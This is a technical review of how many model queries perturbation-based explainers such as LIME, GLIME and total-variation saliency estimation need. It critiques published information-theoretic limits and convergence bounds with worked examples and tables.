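By the formula, two queries should be enough, since 6.04 divided by 3.83 is about 1.6. But with two weights to adjust, a pair of features can reproduce any two answers exactly, unless one feature is missing from both masks or the two features are always kept or removed together. With random masks that keep half the features, about 25 of the 66 pairs fit perfectly on average, and exhaustive search can't distinguish them.

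The formula would still fail with a better method. Even if the explainer knew both weights and there were no noise, each answer could take only four values: zero, the first weight, the second weight or their sum. Two answers have 16 possible combinations, so the explainer could name at most 16 different pairs and would be right at most 24% of the time. The formula is even more misleading when there is less noise. At a noise standard deviation of 0.01, the capacity is 7.14 bits, so the formula suggests that a single query is enough, but the four possible answers to that query limit the success rate to 6%.

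The benchmark in the simulation has this flaw too. It compares H(S), which concerns only the support, with information about both the support and the weights. The comparison happens to be a reasonable guide in this small example, but it isn't guaranteed to be one in general.

### One weak feature can set the cost

The possibility theorem is about large problems, so an example with two queries and 12 features can't refute it, but a larger one can. Suppose d = 1,024, two features matter, and their weights are known to be 1 and 0.1. The noise again has standard deviation 0.1. A query that keeps half the features gives almost exactly one bit about the strong feature, because its weight is ten times the noise's standard deviation. It gives at most 0.16 bits about the weak one. The capacity is therefore about 1.16 bits per query. Identifying the pair takes 19 bits, so the theorem implies that a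 little over 16 queries are enough.

However, information about the strong feature does not help find the weak one. Even if the explainer knew the strong feature, it would need ten bits to pick the weak feature out of the other 1,023. At 0.16 bits per query, that takes about 62 queries. The ratio between the two figures stays roughly the same as d grows, so exact recovery can fail in arbitrarily large problems even when the rate is well below capacity.

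Jin and colleagues had found the right form of the threshold for a fixed number of important features. They proved that the number of measurements needed is close to log₂ d / c(w), where c(w) is the smallest value of

(1/2m) log₂(1 + signal power of the group / noise power)

over all groups of important features, with m the number of features in the group. Every group must be identifiable once the others are known, and the hardest group determines the cost. Their result allows any measurement matrix within a limit on average power, and masks are a special case, which can only need more queries. Karakaya and Ercetin's proof outline skips this step. It adds up the chances of confusing the true support with each wrong one and then asserts that the sum vanishes whenever the rate is below C. Wrong supports that share the strong feature are much harder to rule out than the rest, and C has no term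 for them.

The boundary is even less sharp when the weights are random. In the 12-feature simulation, a weight can be very close to zero. After 16 queries, the standard error of its estimate is about 0.04, even for a method that already knows which two features matter. In about 6% of trials, at least one of the two true weights is closer to zero than that, and the exhaustive search will often choose a feature with no effect in its place. Jin and colleagues concluded that with random weights one generally has to tolerate some probability of error, which is the chance that c(w) is too small for the number of measurements.

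*Limits on Support Recovery with Probabilistic Models* (Scarlett and Cevher, 2015) developed this into a general theory. It treats the unknown weights as a random state of the channel, drawn once and shared by all measurements. The probability of error is then roughly the chance that n falls below a threshold that depends on the weights drawn. A sharp jump from failure to success occurs only if the threshold is nearly the same for all likely draws. For linear models, the paper obtains exact recovery when the weights come from a discrete set. For normally distributed weights, its results concern recovery of a chosen fraction of the support, which is more realistic when some weights are close to zero.

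Random weights also undermine the claim that the probability of error must approach 1 at rates above capacity. Karakaya and Ercetin's proof assumes that the message fixes all the weights, but their simulation draws the weights separately. When the drawn weights happen to be large, a method can recover the support at a rate above the average capacity, so the probability of success need not approach 0.

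### Gaps in the impossibility proof

The proof of the impossibility theorem adds up what the explainer learns at each step. By the chain rule, the information that the masks and answers carry about the message is a sum of two terms per query:

information in the choice of mask + information in the answer, given the mask

Both terms are conditional on the earlier masks and answers. Karakaya and Ercetin drop the first term because it is never negative. But the proof needs an upper bound, and dropping a nonnegative term can make the sum smaller.

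The omission matters because the paper's appendix explicitly lets the choice of masks depend on the hidden message. The first mask could then keep exactly the features that matter, and anyone who saw it could identify the support without querying the model. The theorem as stated is therefore false. It can be fixed by requiring the explainer to choose its masks without access to the support, as any real explainer must. The first term is then zero.

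The bound needs one more correction when masks depend on earlier answers, because Karakaya and Ercetin compute C from what is known before the first query, and each answer changes what is known. According to *Tight Lower Bounds for State Tomography with Limited Entanglement* (2026), which is about measuring quantum states, a one-step bound of this kind can't simply be reused after conditioning on earlier outcomes. *Lower Bounds for Adaptive Sparse Recovery* (2012) avoids the problem by using the explainer's updated beliefs to bound the information from each measurement.

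The treatment of misfit causes more trouble in practice. Karakaya and Ercetin replace the misfit with Gaussian noise of the same variance and correctly describe the result as a worst-case lower bound on capacity. *Worst-Case Additive Noise in Wireless Networks* (Shomorony and Avestimehr, 2012) explains that Gaussian noise gives the lowest capacity of any independent noise with a given variance. For a Gaussian signal, *Comparison of Channels* (2016) gives a similar inequality that requires the noise only to be uncorrelated with the signal, which is closer to the case of a least-squares misfit. But a proof of impossibility needs an upper bound on capacity, so a lower bound doesn't help.

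A limit that assumes Gaussian noise can greatly overstate the number of queries needed. For example, if a feature has weight 1 and the error is always +2 or −2, the possible answers are −2 and 2 without the feature, and −1 and 3 with it. One answer therefore shows for certain whether the feature was kept, which is one bit of information. Gaussian noise with the same variance would allow at most 0.044 bits per answer, so a limit based on it would overstate the number of queries by a factor of at least 23.

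Upper bounds exist for some kinds of noise. *Sharp moment-entropy inequalities and capacity bounds for log-concave distributions* (2018) proves that symmetric noise with a log-concave density, a class that includes the normal and uniform distributions, adds at most 0.254 bits per use to the Gaussian capacity. There is no reason to expect a surrogate's misfit to belong to this class. In the four-word review, the misfit took only the values 0.025 and −0.025, much like the error in this example.

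### Curvature and the error floor

Karakaya and Ercetin also compared random noise with misfit, using fewer queries than features. The true weights were +1 or −1 on the k important features, and the answers followed

y = z·w + α zᵀQz + noise

The fixed matrix Q describes interactions between pairs of features. The number α sets the strength of these interactions, which the researchers call curvature. They fitted ridge regression and the Lasso to each data set and kept the k largest weights from each fit.

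With noise and no curvature, both methods went from almost certain failure to almost certain success as the noise decreased, and the Lasso made this transition at a higher noise level than ridge regression. With curvature and no noise, the Lasso kept its advantage while the interactions were weak. As the interactions grew comparable to the linear part, both methods reached an error floor, a failure rate that did not approach zero even when the linear signal was moderately strong relative to the interactions. Karakaya and Ercetin attribute this floor to the impossibility theorem, arguing that the information in the answers levels off below H(S).

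The experiment doesn't support that explanation. The floor comes from fitting a linear model to a nonlinear function. The experiment has no noise and Q is fixed, so someone who knew Q and α could subtract the interaction term from every answer and be left with an exact linear problem. Someone who didn't know them could try to estimate the interactions along with the weights. That might take many more queries, but no information-theoretic limit rules it out.

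Part of the floor may even come from how the experiment defines a correct answer. Because a mask contains only zeros and ones, zᵢ² equals zᵢ, so the diagonal of Q simply adds to the linear weights. The off-diagonal terms also have a linear part. If the masks keep each feature with probability one half, the target weight of feature i is

wᵢ + α × (sum of row i of Q)

Target weights can therefore be large for features outside the original support and small for features inside it. With unlimited queries, LIME would converge to these weights. If the features with the k largest target weights differ from the original support, the result counts as an error no matter how large n becomes, even though the surrogate is the best linear description of the model.

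### How finely can an image be divided?

Smaller image patches allow a more precise explanation but increase the number of features. Karakaya and Ercetin define the critical resolution as the largest number of features d for which H(S) is at most nC. They argue that no method can recover the explanation beyond this resolution, which makes the usual grouping of pixels into super-pixels necessary as well as convenient. They suggest that splitting text into very small tokens could cause similar problems for TokenSHAP, a query-based explainer for language models, but leave testing this to future work.

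An experiment demonstrated the effect with a standard photograph of an astronaut and an artificial model that adds up the brightness inside a rectangle around the face, plus Gaussian noise. The photograph was divided into d super-pixels, and for each value of d, n = 300 masked images were sent to the model, a ridge regression was fitted, and the correlation between the fitted and true importance maps was measured. The correlation was high when d was well below 150, fell quickly as d approached 300, and eventually dropped towards zero. In a separate illustration with 800 queries, an explanation with about 60 super-pixels identified the face, but one with about 10,000 individual pixels did not.

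The collapse near d = n is expected from a dense regression, which has to estimate a weight for every patch. It occurs far below the critical resolution. If five patches matter and each query supplies one bit, the critical resolution is about 2,670 patches with 50 queries and about 3 × 10¹⁸ with 300.

Those figures hold k at five, as the definition of critical resolution does, but dividing the photograph more finely also cuts the face into more pieces. If the face covers 5% of the picture, it takes up 3 of 60 patches or 15 of 300. Identifying those 15 patches takes 83 bits, so each of 300 queries would need to supply 0.28 bits. With equal weights and half the patches kept, the Gaussian formula rules this out only once the noise is nearly three times the effect of a single patch.

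A second experiment on the same photograph is a better test because it used the Lasso. As the number of patches grew, H(S) rose while the estimated information from the fixed number of queries stayed roughly constant. The correlation with the true map remained high until H(S) exceeded the information estimate, then dropped sharply. This suggests a limit that applies to all masking methods, but the estimate again mixes information about the weights with information about the support, and the Lasso's failure doesn't show that every other method would fail.

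The same drop could also occur because each smaller patch contributes less brightness to the total while the noise stays the same. Going from 60 patches to 300 cuts each patch's weight to about a fifth. The required number of queries can grow with 1/w_min², so this alone could multiply the number of queries by 25.

Whether exact recovery is impossible also depends on which supports are considered possible. Suppose 500 pixels matter in a picture of 100 by 100 pixels. If every set of 500 pixels is equally likely, identifying the support takes about 2,860 bits, or an average of 3.6 bits from each of 800 queries, and modest noise could rule out exact recovery. If the important pixels were known to form a rectangle, identifying them would take fewer than 25 bits, because the picture contains only about 25.5 million rectangles. Neighboring pixels usually matter together, so a limit that treats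 all sets of pixels alike can greatly overstate the difficulty.

### The limit that remains

The lower bound survives under three conditions. The masks must not depend on the hidden support or on earlier answers, all supports must be equally likely beforehand, and C must be a true upper limit on the information from one query. The standard tool is Fano's inequality, which Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, apply to many problems of this kind. It gives

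probability of error ≥ 1 − (nC + 1)/H(S)

If the queries supply only half of the required bits, a method must fail about half the time when H(S) is large. This is weaker than the original claim of near-certain failure, but it holds for any method of analysing the answers, regardless of computing time. The sparse condition n > (k/C) log₂(d/k) is therefore still an approximate minimum for reliable recovery, but meeting it does not guarantee recovery.

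Counting the possible outputs gives another limit, which doesn't depend on noise or linearity. Suppose a model's output depends on exactly k features, in any way, including through interactions. Masking can then produce at most 2ᵏ different outputs, one for each combination of those features kept or removed. Even an explainer given all these outputs in advance, but not told which features matter, could receive at most 2^(kn) different sequences of answers from n queries. Its chance of identifying the right set is therefore at most 2^(kn) divided by the number of possible supports. To be sure of success, it needs at least H(S)/k queries. This holds even if each mask depends on earlier answers, and independent noise cannot make the task easier. The limit assumes that the mask fully determines the altered input, as it does when LIME deletes words or blanks out patches.

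The table below compares the two limits for k = 5. Its last two columns give the n at which nC equals H(S) for Gaussian noise.

| Features (d) | Bits in the support | Minimum for any model that uses five features | Signal variance 3 times the noise (C = 1) | Signal variance 0.15 times the noise (C = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 26.2 | 6 | 27 | 262 |
| 1,000 | 42.9 | 9 | 43 | 430 |
| 10,000 | 59.5 | 12 | 60 | 596 |

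LIME's usual settings are far above these minimums. If a review has 200 distinct words and five are important, identifying those five takes 31.2 bits, or about 0.006 bits for each of the default 5,000 queries. With Gaussian noise, the limit would matter only if the signal's variance were less than 1% of the noise variance. When an ordinary run of LIME returns the wrong words, the cause is therefore more likely to be the misfit, the weighting of the queries or the selection rule than a shortage of information. Captum's default of 50 queries is much closer to the limit. Each query would have to provide 0.62 bits, which requires a signal variance at least 1.4 times that of the noise.

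## How many samples does LIME need before its answer settles?

LIME normally uses far more queries than the information limits require, yet two runs on the same input can still list different features. Tan and colleagues explained one image twice with 16,384 queries each time, changing only the random seed. The two explanations had a Jaccard index below 0.4, where the index is the number of features both lists share divided by the number in either list. Two lists of 20 features with an index of 0.4 share about 11.

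Runs differ because each draws its own random masks, but this matters only when the model's output isn't exactly linear in the mask. If it were, an unpenalised fit to any d + 1 independent masks would return the target weights, and all runs would agree. Otherwise, the fitted weights contain an error that varies with the masks drawn. This error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, and whether it changes the list of features depends on how far apart the target weights are.

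### Near-ties at the cut-off

Suppose two patches of an image compete for the last place in an explanation, with target weights of 0.30 and 0.28. LIME keeps each patch with probability one half, all queries count equally, and the misfit has a standard deviation of 0.2. Each column of masks has variance 1/4, so each fitted weight has a variance of about 0.2²/(n/4) = 0.16/n. If the errors in the two weights are uncorrelated, the difference between them has variance 0.32/n. The probability that LIME ranks the two patches correctly is then

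Φ(0.02/√(0.32/n))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. To reach 99%, the expression in brackets must be 2.33, which takes about 4,300 queries. With the default 1,000, the order is wrong in 13% of runs, and two runs disagree about it 23% of the time.

The cost grows as one over the squared gap:

| Gap between target weights | Queries for 99% correct order | Correct order with 1,000 queries | Correct order with 5,000 queries |
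|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 170 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.05 | 690 | 99.7% | over 99.9% |
| 0.02 | 4,300 | 87% | 99.4% |
| 0.01 | 17,300 | 71% | 89% |

These figures assume that n is much larger than d. For an image with 60 patches, least squares needs roughly 60 more queries in each row.

Tables and text need somewhat more queries for the same gap. With four ranges per column, a mask entry has variance 3/16, and a gap of 0.02 takes about 5,800 queries. According to Mardaoui and Garreau's wide-kernel formulas, the dependence between deleted words in text raises the variance of each weight from 4/n to about 6/n times the variance of the misfit, so the same gap takes about 6,500 queries. Both figures are above the default of 5,000.

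Getting a whole list right involves more comparisons. If the list has five of 60 patches, each of the five must rank above each of the other 55, which makes 275 comparisons. If every gap is at least 0.02, about 12,600 queries are enough to keep the total chance of a mistake below 1%. This is only three times the number needed for a single pair, because the number of queries grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Halving the smallest gap quadruples the number of queries needed.

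More queries cannot break an exact tie, and a list longer than k can make exact ties unavoidable. Suppose five of 40 patches raise the model's output and the other 35 have a target weight of zero. If the list has 20 places, a method that always finds the five must still fill the other 15 by chance. Two such lists share about 11 patches on average, so their Jaccard index is about 0.4. A low index may therefore mean only that the list is too long.

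### Closeness weights and the ridge penalty

At LIME's default settings, weighting the queries by closeness loses little precision. In an image with 40 patches, a typical mask removes half of them and gets a weight of about 0.5. The weights vary little, so 1,000 queries are about as informative as 940 equally weighted ones. In text, the number of deleted words varies more, and 5,000 queries are about as informative as 3,300 equally weighted ones. The ridge penalty matters even less. For images at the default settings, it shrinks the fitted weights by under 1%, and by nearly the same proportion for every patch, so it hardly affects how the patches rank.

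Tan and colleagues studied a narrow kernel combined with Euclidean distance, which gives a very different result. Their weight is exp(−m/σ²), where m is the number of missing patches. At σ = 0.25, each additional missing patch divides the weight by about 8.9 million. In an image with 20 patches, only about 1.3 of every 1,000 random masks remove three patches or fewer. The fit therefore depends on one or two queries, which change from run to run.

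The ridge penalty then dominates the fit. By Tan and colleagues' formulas, LIME would need about nine trillion queries for the data to count as much as the penalty in distinguishing one of the 20 patches from another. With far fewer queries, a patch's fitted weight is roughly the sum of the weighted outputs from the queries that kept it, so every patch in the most heavily weighted query gets almost the same tiny weight, whatever its effect on the model.

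To measure the instability, Tan and colleagues took one image from each of 100 randomly chosen classes in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They explained the predictions of ResNet18, an image classifier, using ten random seeds per image. They kept the division into patches fixed, so only the masks varied. At σ = 0.25, the average Jaccard index for the top 20 patches was about 0.4 even with more than 2,000 queries. Two random lists of 20 patches would score about 0.2 for an image with 60 patches and 0.33 for one with 40.

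They also removed each suspected cause separately. Giving all queries equal weight made LIME clearly more stable at σ = 0.25 and 0.5, while removing the ridge penalty helped only slightly. At σ = 1 and σ = 5, neither change made much difference. The loss of effective queries therefore seems to matter more than the penalty. A second image model gave similar results, and LIME's stability on 100 film reviews again improved as the kernel widened.

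However, this experiment differs from an ordinary image run because Tan and colleagues used Euclidean distance. They kept LIME's default kernel width for images, 0.25, but the library combines that width with cosine distance. The cosine distance between a mask and the original is never more than 1, so with the default settings no query's weight falls below about 0.0003, however many patches the image has.

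### What the convergence theorems guarantee

In *Explaining the Explainer*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) proved an early convergence result for a simplified version of tabular LIME applied to linear models. The distance between the fitted and target weights shrinks in proportion to √(ln(1/η)/n), where n is the number of queries and η is the accepted probability of failure, so halving the error takes four times as many queries.

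Later theorems cover any model with bounded outputs and state how many queries are enough. For images, Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, proved that the fitted weights lie within a Euclidean distance ε of the target weights, with probability at least 1 − η, whenever

n ≥ max(2¹⁵ d⁴ e^(2/ν²), 2²¹ d⁷ max(M, M²) e^(4/ν²)/ε²) × ln(8d/η)

Here M is the largest absolute output of the model, and ν is the kernel width in the closeness weights exp(−D²/(2ν²)). The second term in the maximum is usually the largest, so n is of order d⁷e^(4/ν²)/ε² times a logarithm.

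The table compares this bound with the others for M = 1, omitting constants and logarithms. Garreau and von Luxburg derived the tabular bound, Mardaoui and Garreau derived the text bound, and Tan and colleagues derived the last two.

| Version | Number of queries that is enough |
|---|---|
| Tables, p ranges per column | d⁷ p⁸ e^(2/ν²) / (c^(4d) ε²) |
| Text | d⁹ e^(10/ν²) / ε² |
| Images, cosine distance | d⁷ e^(4/ν²) / ε² |
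| Images, Euclidean distance | d⁵ 2^(4d) e^(4/σ²) / ε² |
| Images, GLIME's binomial sampling | d⁵ e^(4/σ²) / ε² |

In the first row, c = 1/p + (1 − 1/p)e^(−1/(2ν²)). The last two rows use σ because Tan and colleagues write the weights as exp(−D²/σ²). The LIME bound shown here comes from the proof in their paper's appendix. The main text prints a larger bound, which contains 2^(8d).

The first three bounds assume no penalty, and the last two allow a ridge penalty. None covers LIME's selection step, and none uses sparsity, which can reduce the number of queries other methods need. But they do imply a guarantee for rankings. If the fitted weights are within ε of the target weights, any two features whose target weights differ by more than 1.41ε will be ranked in the right order. To guarantee the order of the near-tie with a gap of 0.02, ε would have to be about 0.014.

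### Where the factors come from

The proofs share one argument. Without a penalty, the fitted weights are Aₙ⁻¹bₙ. The matrix Aₙ is the average of π z zᵀ over the queries, and the vector bₙ is the average of π z y, where y is the model's answer and z has an extra entry of 1 for the constant w₀. As n grows, these averages approach fixed limits A and b, and the target weights are A⁻¹b. Once Aₙ is close enough to A, the error is at most

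2‖A⁻¹‖ ‖bₙ − b‖ + 2‖A⁻¹‖² ‖b‖ ‖Aₙ − A‖

The second term determines the final bound. For images, Garreau and Mardaoui limit its parts as follows:

- **Sampling error in the matrix:** ‖Aₙ − A‖ is at most d√(32 ln(8d/η)/n) with high probability.
- **Size of the answers:** ‖b‖ is at most about M√d.
- **Amplification of errors:** ‖A⁻¹‖ is at most 8d e^(1/ν²), and it enters squared.

The product contains the factors d² × √d × d = d^3.5 and e^(2/ν²), divided by √n. If we require it to be smaller than a fraction of ε and solve for n, the factors are squared, so the lower limit on n contains d⁷, e^(4/ν²) and 1/ε².

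The text bound is larger because the limit on ‖A⁻¹‖ is larger: 70d^1.5 e^(5/(2ν²)). The bound includes the fourth power of this limit, which contributes d⁶ and e^(10/ν²). The other two parts together contribute d³, for a total of d⁹. Mardaoui and Garreau suspect that d^1.5 could be replaced by d, which would reduce d⁹ to d⁷.

The factor 2^(4d) comes from Euclidean distance. With a very narrow kernel, only the unaltered image and its nearest neighbours have noticeable weight, and a random mask leaves the image unaltered with probability 2⁻ᵈ. This can make ‖A⁻¹‖ grow like 2ᵈ, and raising that to the fourth power gives 2^(4d). The factor c^(−4d) in the tabular bound arises the same way. With two ranges per column and a very narrow kernel, c is close to ½, so the two factors agree. Cosine distance avoids the problem because it limits how small a weight can become.

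With ten columns and four ranges, the tabular factor is only about 14 at the default width, but about 1.2 million at ν = 1. The guarantee therefore worsens exponentially with the number of columns when the kernel is narrow.

### How far the bounds are from practice

For an image with 60 patches, outputs between 0 and 1, ε = 0.1 and η = 0.05, Garreau and Mardaoui's bound is about 3 × 10⁴⁹ queries at the default width. A variance calculation like the one for near-ties suggests that about 1,000 are enough. With a misfit of 0.2, the expected squared errors of the 60 weights add up to 9.6/n after n queries, so at 960 queries the weights are typically a distance of 0.1 from their limiting values. The tabular bound for ten columns, with the same ε and η, is about 3 × 10²⁰ queries.

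Much of the excess comes from the limit on ‖A⁻¹‖. The proof for images allows every query to have the smallest possible weight, 0.0003, although a typical query has a weight of about 0.5. With 60 patches, this makes the limit over four billion, while the actual value of ‖A⁻¹‖ is below 200. The bound on n contains the fourth power of the limit, so this step alone makes the bound more than 10²⁹ times larger.

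Part of the growth with d comes from the constant w₀, which readers of an explanation don't look at. If each patch is masked independently with probability 1/2 and all samples are weighted equally, the variance of w₀ is d + 1 times the misfit variance divided by n. For the coefficient of a single patch, the multiplier is 4 for any number of patches.

The proof for images also has a small gap. It derives a lower bound containing e^(−1/ν²) for one of its quantities, but the next step uses the stronger e^(−1/(2ν²)). With the derived bound, the final exponent would be 6/ν² rather than 4/ν². The theorem may well be true as stated, since the actual quantities at the default width are far from either limit.

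In repeated runs, LIME's weights settle with far fewer samples than the theorems guarantee. Garreau and von Luxburg ran tabular LIME 100 times on linear models with 10 and 20 columns, using 5,000 queries per run, and the fitted weights matched the predicted target weights. Mardaoui and Garreau did the same for a small decision tree and a linear model on reviews with 35 and 29 distinct words. They found the weights less stable for longer texts, but by much less than d⁹ would suggest. Garreau and Mardaoui needed only 1,000 queries per run to get close to the predicted weights for a simple shape detector on images of digits.

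Those models are simple, so the runs don't show that 5,000 queries are enough for a large neural network. But the theorems don't show that LIME needs more, because they only give a number of queries that is enough, and a sharper proof could lower that number without any change to the method.

### Drawing the masks near the input

GLIME, the framework of Tan and colleagues, samples masks near the original image more often instead of giving them more weight. Its binomial version, GLIME-BINOMIAL, keeps each patch independently with probability 1/(1 + e^(−1/σ²)) and weights all queries equally. Without a regularization penalty, its feature weights converge to exactly the same values as those of LIME with the same Euclidean kernel.

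Tan and colleagues say that this version converges exponentially faster than LIME. Their proof compares two upper bounds that differ by 2^(4d), but comparing upper bounds can't establish a speed-up by itself. The effective sample size gives a better reason to expect one. With uniform masks and a very narrow kernel, each additional patch halves the effective sample size, so nearly all queries are wasted. At σ = 5 and 40 patches, uniform masks give an effective sample size of 98% of the queries, so this version can improve little on them.

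In the ImageNet experiments, two versions of GLIME gave stable lists with 200 to 400 queries at σ = 0.25. The table shows the Jaccard index for the top 20 patches with 128 and 1,024 queries. GLIME-GAUSS adds normally distributed noise instead of removing patches. ALIME, an earlier method, uses a separate neural network to measure closeness.

| Kernel width or noise level (σ) | GLIME-BINOMIAL | GLIME-GAUSS | ALIME |
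|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.952 → 0.998 | 0.872 → 0.911 | 0.618 → 0.803 |
| 0.5 | 0.596 → 0.772 | 0.875 → 0.912 | 0.525 → 0.688 |
| 1 | 0.533 → 0.725 | 0.883 → 0.915 | 0.519 → 0.660 |
| 5 | 0.493 → 0.661 | 0.865 → 0.910 | 0.489 → 0.640 |

The near-perfect stability scores of GLIME-BINOMIAL at σ = 0.25 are suspicious. The method's formula removes a given patch about once in 8.9 million draws. For an image with 60 patches, over 99% of runs with 1,024 queries would contain only copies of the original. The regression would then give every patch the same weight, and the software's tie-breaking rule would produce the same list each time. The published scores are slightly below 1, so the code may not have followed the formula exactly. Even so, a high stability score doesn't show that a list is well estimated, because a list that contains no information about the model can score just as high.

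The σ = 5 row is more useful to people who run LIME with its defaults. At that width, GLIME-BINOMIAL keeps each patch with probability 0.51 and counts all queries equally, which is close to what default image LIME effectively does. A score of 0.661 means two runs with about 1,000 queries each share roughly 16 of their top 20 patches.

GLIME-GAUSS is stable at every noise level, but it estimates different target weights than LIME does. Tan and colleagues prove that, when the features are individual pixels and there is no penalty, these weights are the model's slopes averaged over noisy copies of the input. Its high scores therefore don't show that it estimates LIME's target weights more efficiently.

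### Letting a test choose the number of queries

LIME needs more samples when the gaps are narrower, so a fixed n can be wasteful or too small. Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021), in *S-LIME*, use a hypothesis test based on the central limit theorem to decide how many samples a stable explanation needs. They report that the method was effective on simulated and real data. Tan and colleagues object that it greatly increases computing time.

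The near-tie example shows how such a test can work. After 1,000 queries, the difference between the two fitted weights has a standard error of 0.018. A fitted gap of 0.02 is then only 1.12 standard errors from zero, while 99% confidence in the order requires 2.33. Because the standard error is proportional to 1/√n, the sample must grow by a factor of (2.33/1.12)², or about 4.3, which again gives 4,300 queries.

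A single test isn't enough, because the fitted gap is uncertain. If the gap had been 0.04 by chance in the first run, the same calculation would have given a sample size of only about 1,080 queries. The explainer should therefore test again on the larger sample. But if it keeps testing until one result looks decisive, it will too often rank one feature above the other, so it needs a stricter threshold for each test. It also needs an upper limit on n, because the test may never separate two features with equal target weights. If it reaches that limit, it should report a tie.

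Users of ordinary LIME can get much of this information by repeating the run. Garreau and von Luxburg usually report 100 runs and show the spread of every weight, because the ranking changes from run to run. Ten runs of 1,000 queries use the same number of queries as one run of 10,000. If n is much larger than d, averaging the weights from the ten runs gives nearly the same precision as the single run, and the spread across runs shows which places in the ranking are uncertain.

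### Stable answers that are still wrong

The easiest way to make LIME stable is to fix its random seed, but each run then gives the same list with the same error. Deterministic variants have a similar weakness. DLIME, for example, replaces the random samples with a cluster of training examples near the input, but Tan and colleagues point out that its linear model may still be a poor local approximation.

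Even with unlimited queries, LIME's answer depends on how it alters the input, because each replacement for a removed patch has its own target weights. Tan and colleagues filled removed patches with black, white, red, blue, yellow or the patch's average colour. With more than 2,000 queries, the Jaccard index for the single top-ranked patch stayed below 0.7 across these choices.

Ten participants rated how well explanations of correct predictions matched their intuition, on a scale from 1 to 5. GLIME averaged 3.37 and LIME 2.96. These ratings also don't show whether either method identified the features the model used, because the model may have relied on patches that a person would never have considered.

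Garreau and von Luxburg give an example in which LIME's answer is stable, precise and plainly wrong. They explained a linear model with ten columns, drawing the data for each column evenly from −10 to 10. For a linear model, the target weight of a column is its coefficient multiplied by

(mean of the column in the input's own range) − (average of its means in the other ranges)

With four ranges, the means are −7.5, −2.5, 2.5 and 7.5. An input just above zero falls in the third range, so the multiplier is 2.5 − (−0.83) = 3.33. With five ranges, the means are −8, −4, 0, 4 and 8. The same input falls in the middle range, so the multiplier is zero. In 100 runs of 5,000 queries, all ten fitted weights were close to zero, although the model used every column. More queries would have brought them closer to zero.

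## What can be guaranteed when sparsity is built in?

LIME's convergence theorems do not use sparsity, and the number of queries they require grows at least as fast as the seventh power of d. Two later explainers build sparsity into the fit, and their theorems depend far less on d. One assumes that the important pixels of an image form a few solid regions. The other allows only K nonzero weights and requires the surrogate to reproduce the model's output exactly at the input being explained. Both sets of theorems bound the error in the weights or in the surrogate's predictions, but guaranteeing the correct list of features requires a further condition.

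### Few outlines instead of few pixels

Luo, Barut and Jin, in *Statistically Consistent Saliency Estimation* (2021), add random noise to an image instead of masking parts of it. Their target is the linearly estimated gradient. For an input x and random noise u with mean zero, it is the map of pixel weights γ that minimizes the average of

(f(x + u) − f(x) − γ·u)²

where γ·u is the sum of each weight times the noise in its pixel. If the model is linear near x, γ is simply its slope in each pixel. Otherwise γ is the best linear description over the neighborhood that the noise covers. The minimum has an explicit form:

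γ = Σ⁻¹ × average of (f(x + u) − f(x))u

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the noise, which is known because the explainer chooses the noise. Averaging over n queries instead of all possible noise gives a usable estimate. But for a p₁ × p₂ image with d = p₁p₂ pixels, the estimate's error shrinks only like √(d/n), so n must grow in proportion to the number of pixels to keep the error the same.

To do better, Luo and colleagues penalize the total variation of the map, the sum of the absolute differences between the weights of neighboring pixels. A matrix D computes these differences, one for each pair of neighbors, so the penalty is ‖Dγ‖₁. Each nonzero difference is called a jump, and s is the number of jumps. In an image of 28 by 28 pixels, a solid square of 8 by 8 equally important pixels has 64 nonzero weights but only 32 jumps, all along its border. If the same 64 pixels were scattered,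 they could produce up to 256 jumps. The penalty therefore suits models that respond to whole objects.

The estimate is the map g with the smallest total variation among those that agree with the model's answers up to a tolerance L:

minimize ‖Dg‖₁, with every entry of (D⁺)ᵀ(a − Σg) between −L and L

The vector a is the average of (f(x + u) − f(x))u over the n queries, and D⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of D. The optimization problem is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. Solving it for an image of 28 by 28 pixels took under three seconds on an eight-core computer.

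### How many queries the image theorem asks for

With a suitable L, the theorem states that the estimate γ̂ satisfies, with probability at least 1 − η,

‖γ̂ − γ − m‖ ≤ (C_p/(κC_D)) √(s ln(d/η)/n)

C_p grows like the fourth root of d, C_D is the smallest positive singular value of D, and κ depends on the noise. The constant m is needed because adding the same amount to every pixel changes no jump and so leaves the penalty unchanged. The main text has the square of the distance on the left, but the proof in *Supplementary Materials for Statistically Consistent Saliency Estimation* bounds the distance itself.

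Luo and colleagues solve for n and conclude that, ignoring logarithms and constant factors, s√(p₁p₂) queries are needed. The unpenalized estimate needs a number proportional to p₁p₂, so the penalty lowers the order of the number of queries only if s is below √(p₁p₂). For the image of 28 by 28 pixels, there must be fewer than 28 jumps, as in a solid square smaller than 7 by 7.

This order leaves out κ and C_D. For a square image of p by p pixels, C_D is about π/p, or 0.11 at p = 28. Because n depends on 1/C_D², including C_D multiplies the number of queries by about 80 at this size, and by more for larger images. The proof also uses ‖D⁺‖₁ in a step where the inequality requires its square, and correcting this adds another factor of order √d.

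A sharper argument seems possible for the Gaussian noise that Luo and colleagues recommend. With their design, described below, each entry of (D⁺)ᵀa has a standard deviation of at most a constant divided by √n, however large the image is. The number of queries needed to estimate the jumps should then grow only like s ln d, much as it does for the Lasso. Converting accurate jumps into accurate pixel weights would still introduce the factor 1/C_D².

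### Why correlated noise helps

Suppose an estimated map differs from the true one by g. This error is detectable from the queries only if it changes the surrogate's predictions, and the variance of that change is gᵀΣg. The constant κ is the smallest ratio of this variance to ‖Dg‖², the squared size of the error's jumps, over all errors that the penalty leaves possible. When κ is small, two maps with quite different outlines can give nearly the same predictions.

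Luo and colleagues choose Σ proportional to DᵀD, plus a small constant term. This makes the ratio the same for every error with mean zero, so no outline is harder to detect than another. In the resulting noise, an interior pixel has a correlation of about −0.25 with each of its four neighbors. A bright pixel therefore tends to have darker pixels beside it, which gives the noise a high-contrast checkerboard look.

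If the noise is equally strong in both designs, the theorem guarantees at most a fourfold reduction in queries. With independent noise of variance v in each pixel, κ is at least v/8, because ‖Dg‖² ≤ 8‖g‖² for every map g. With the correlated design and the same average variance, κ is about v/3.9. Unless the model is linear near x, the correlated noise also changes the quantity being estimated, and part of any speed-up comes from that change.

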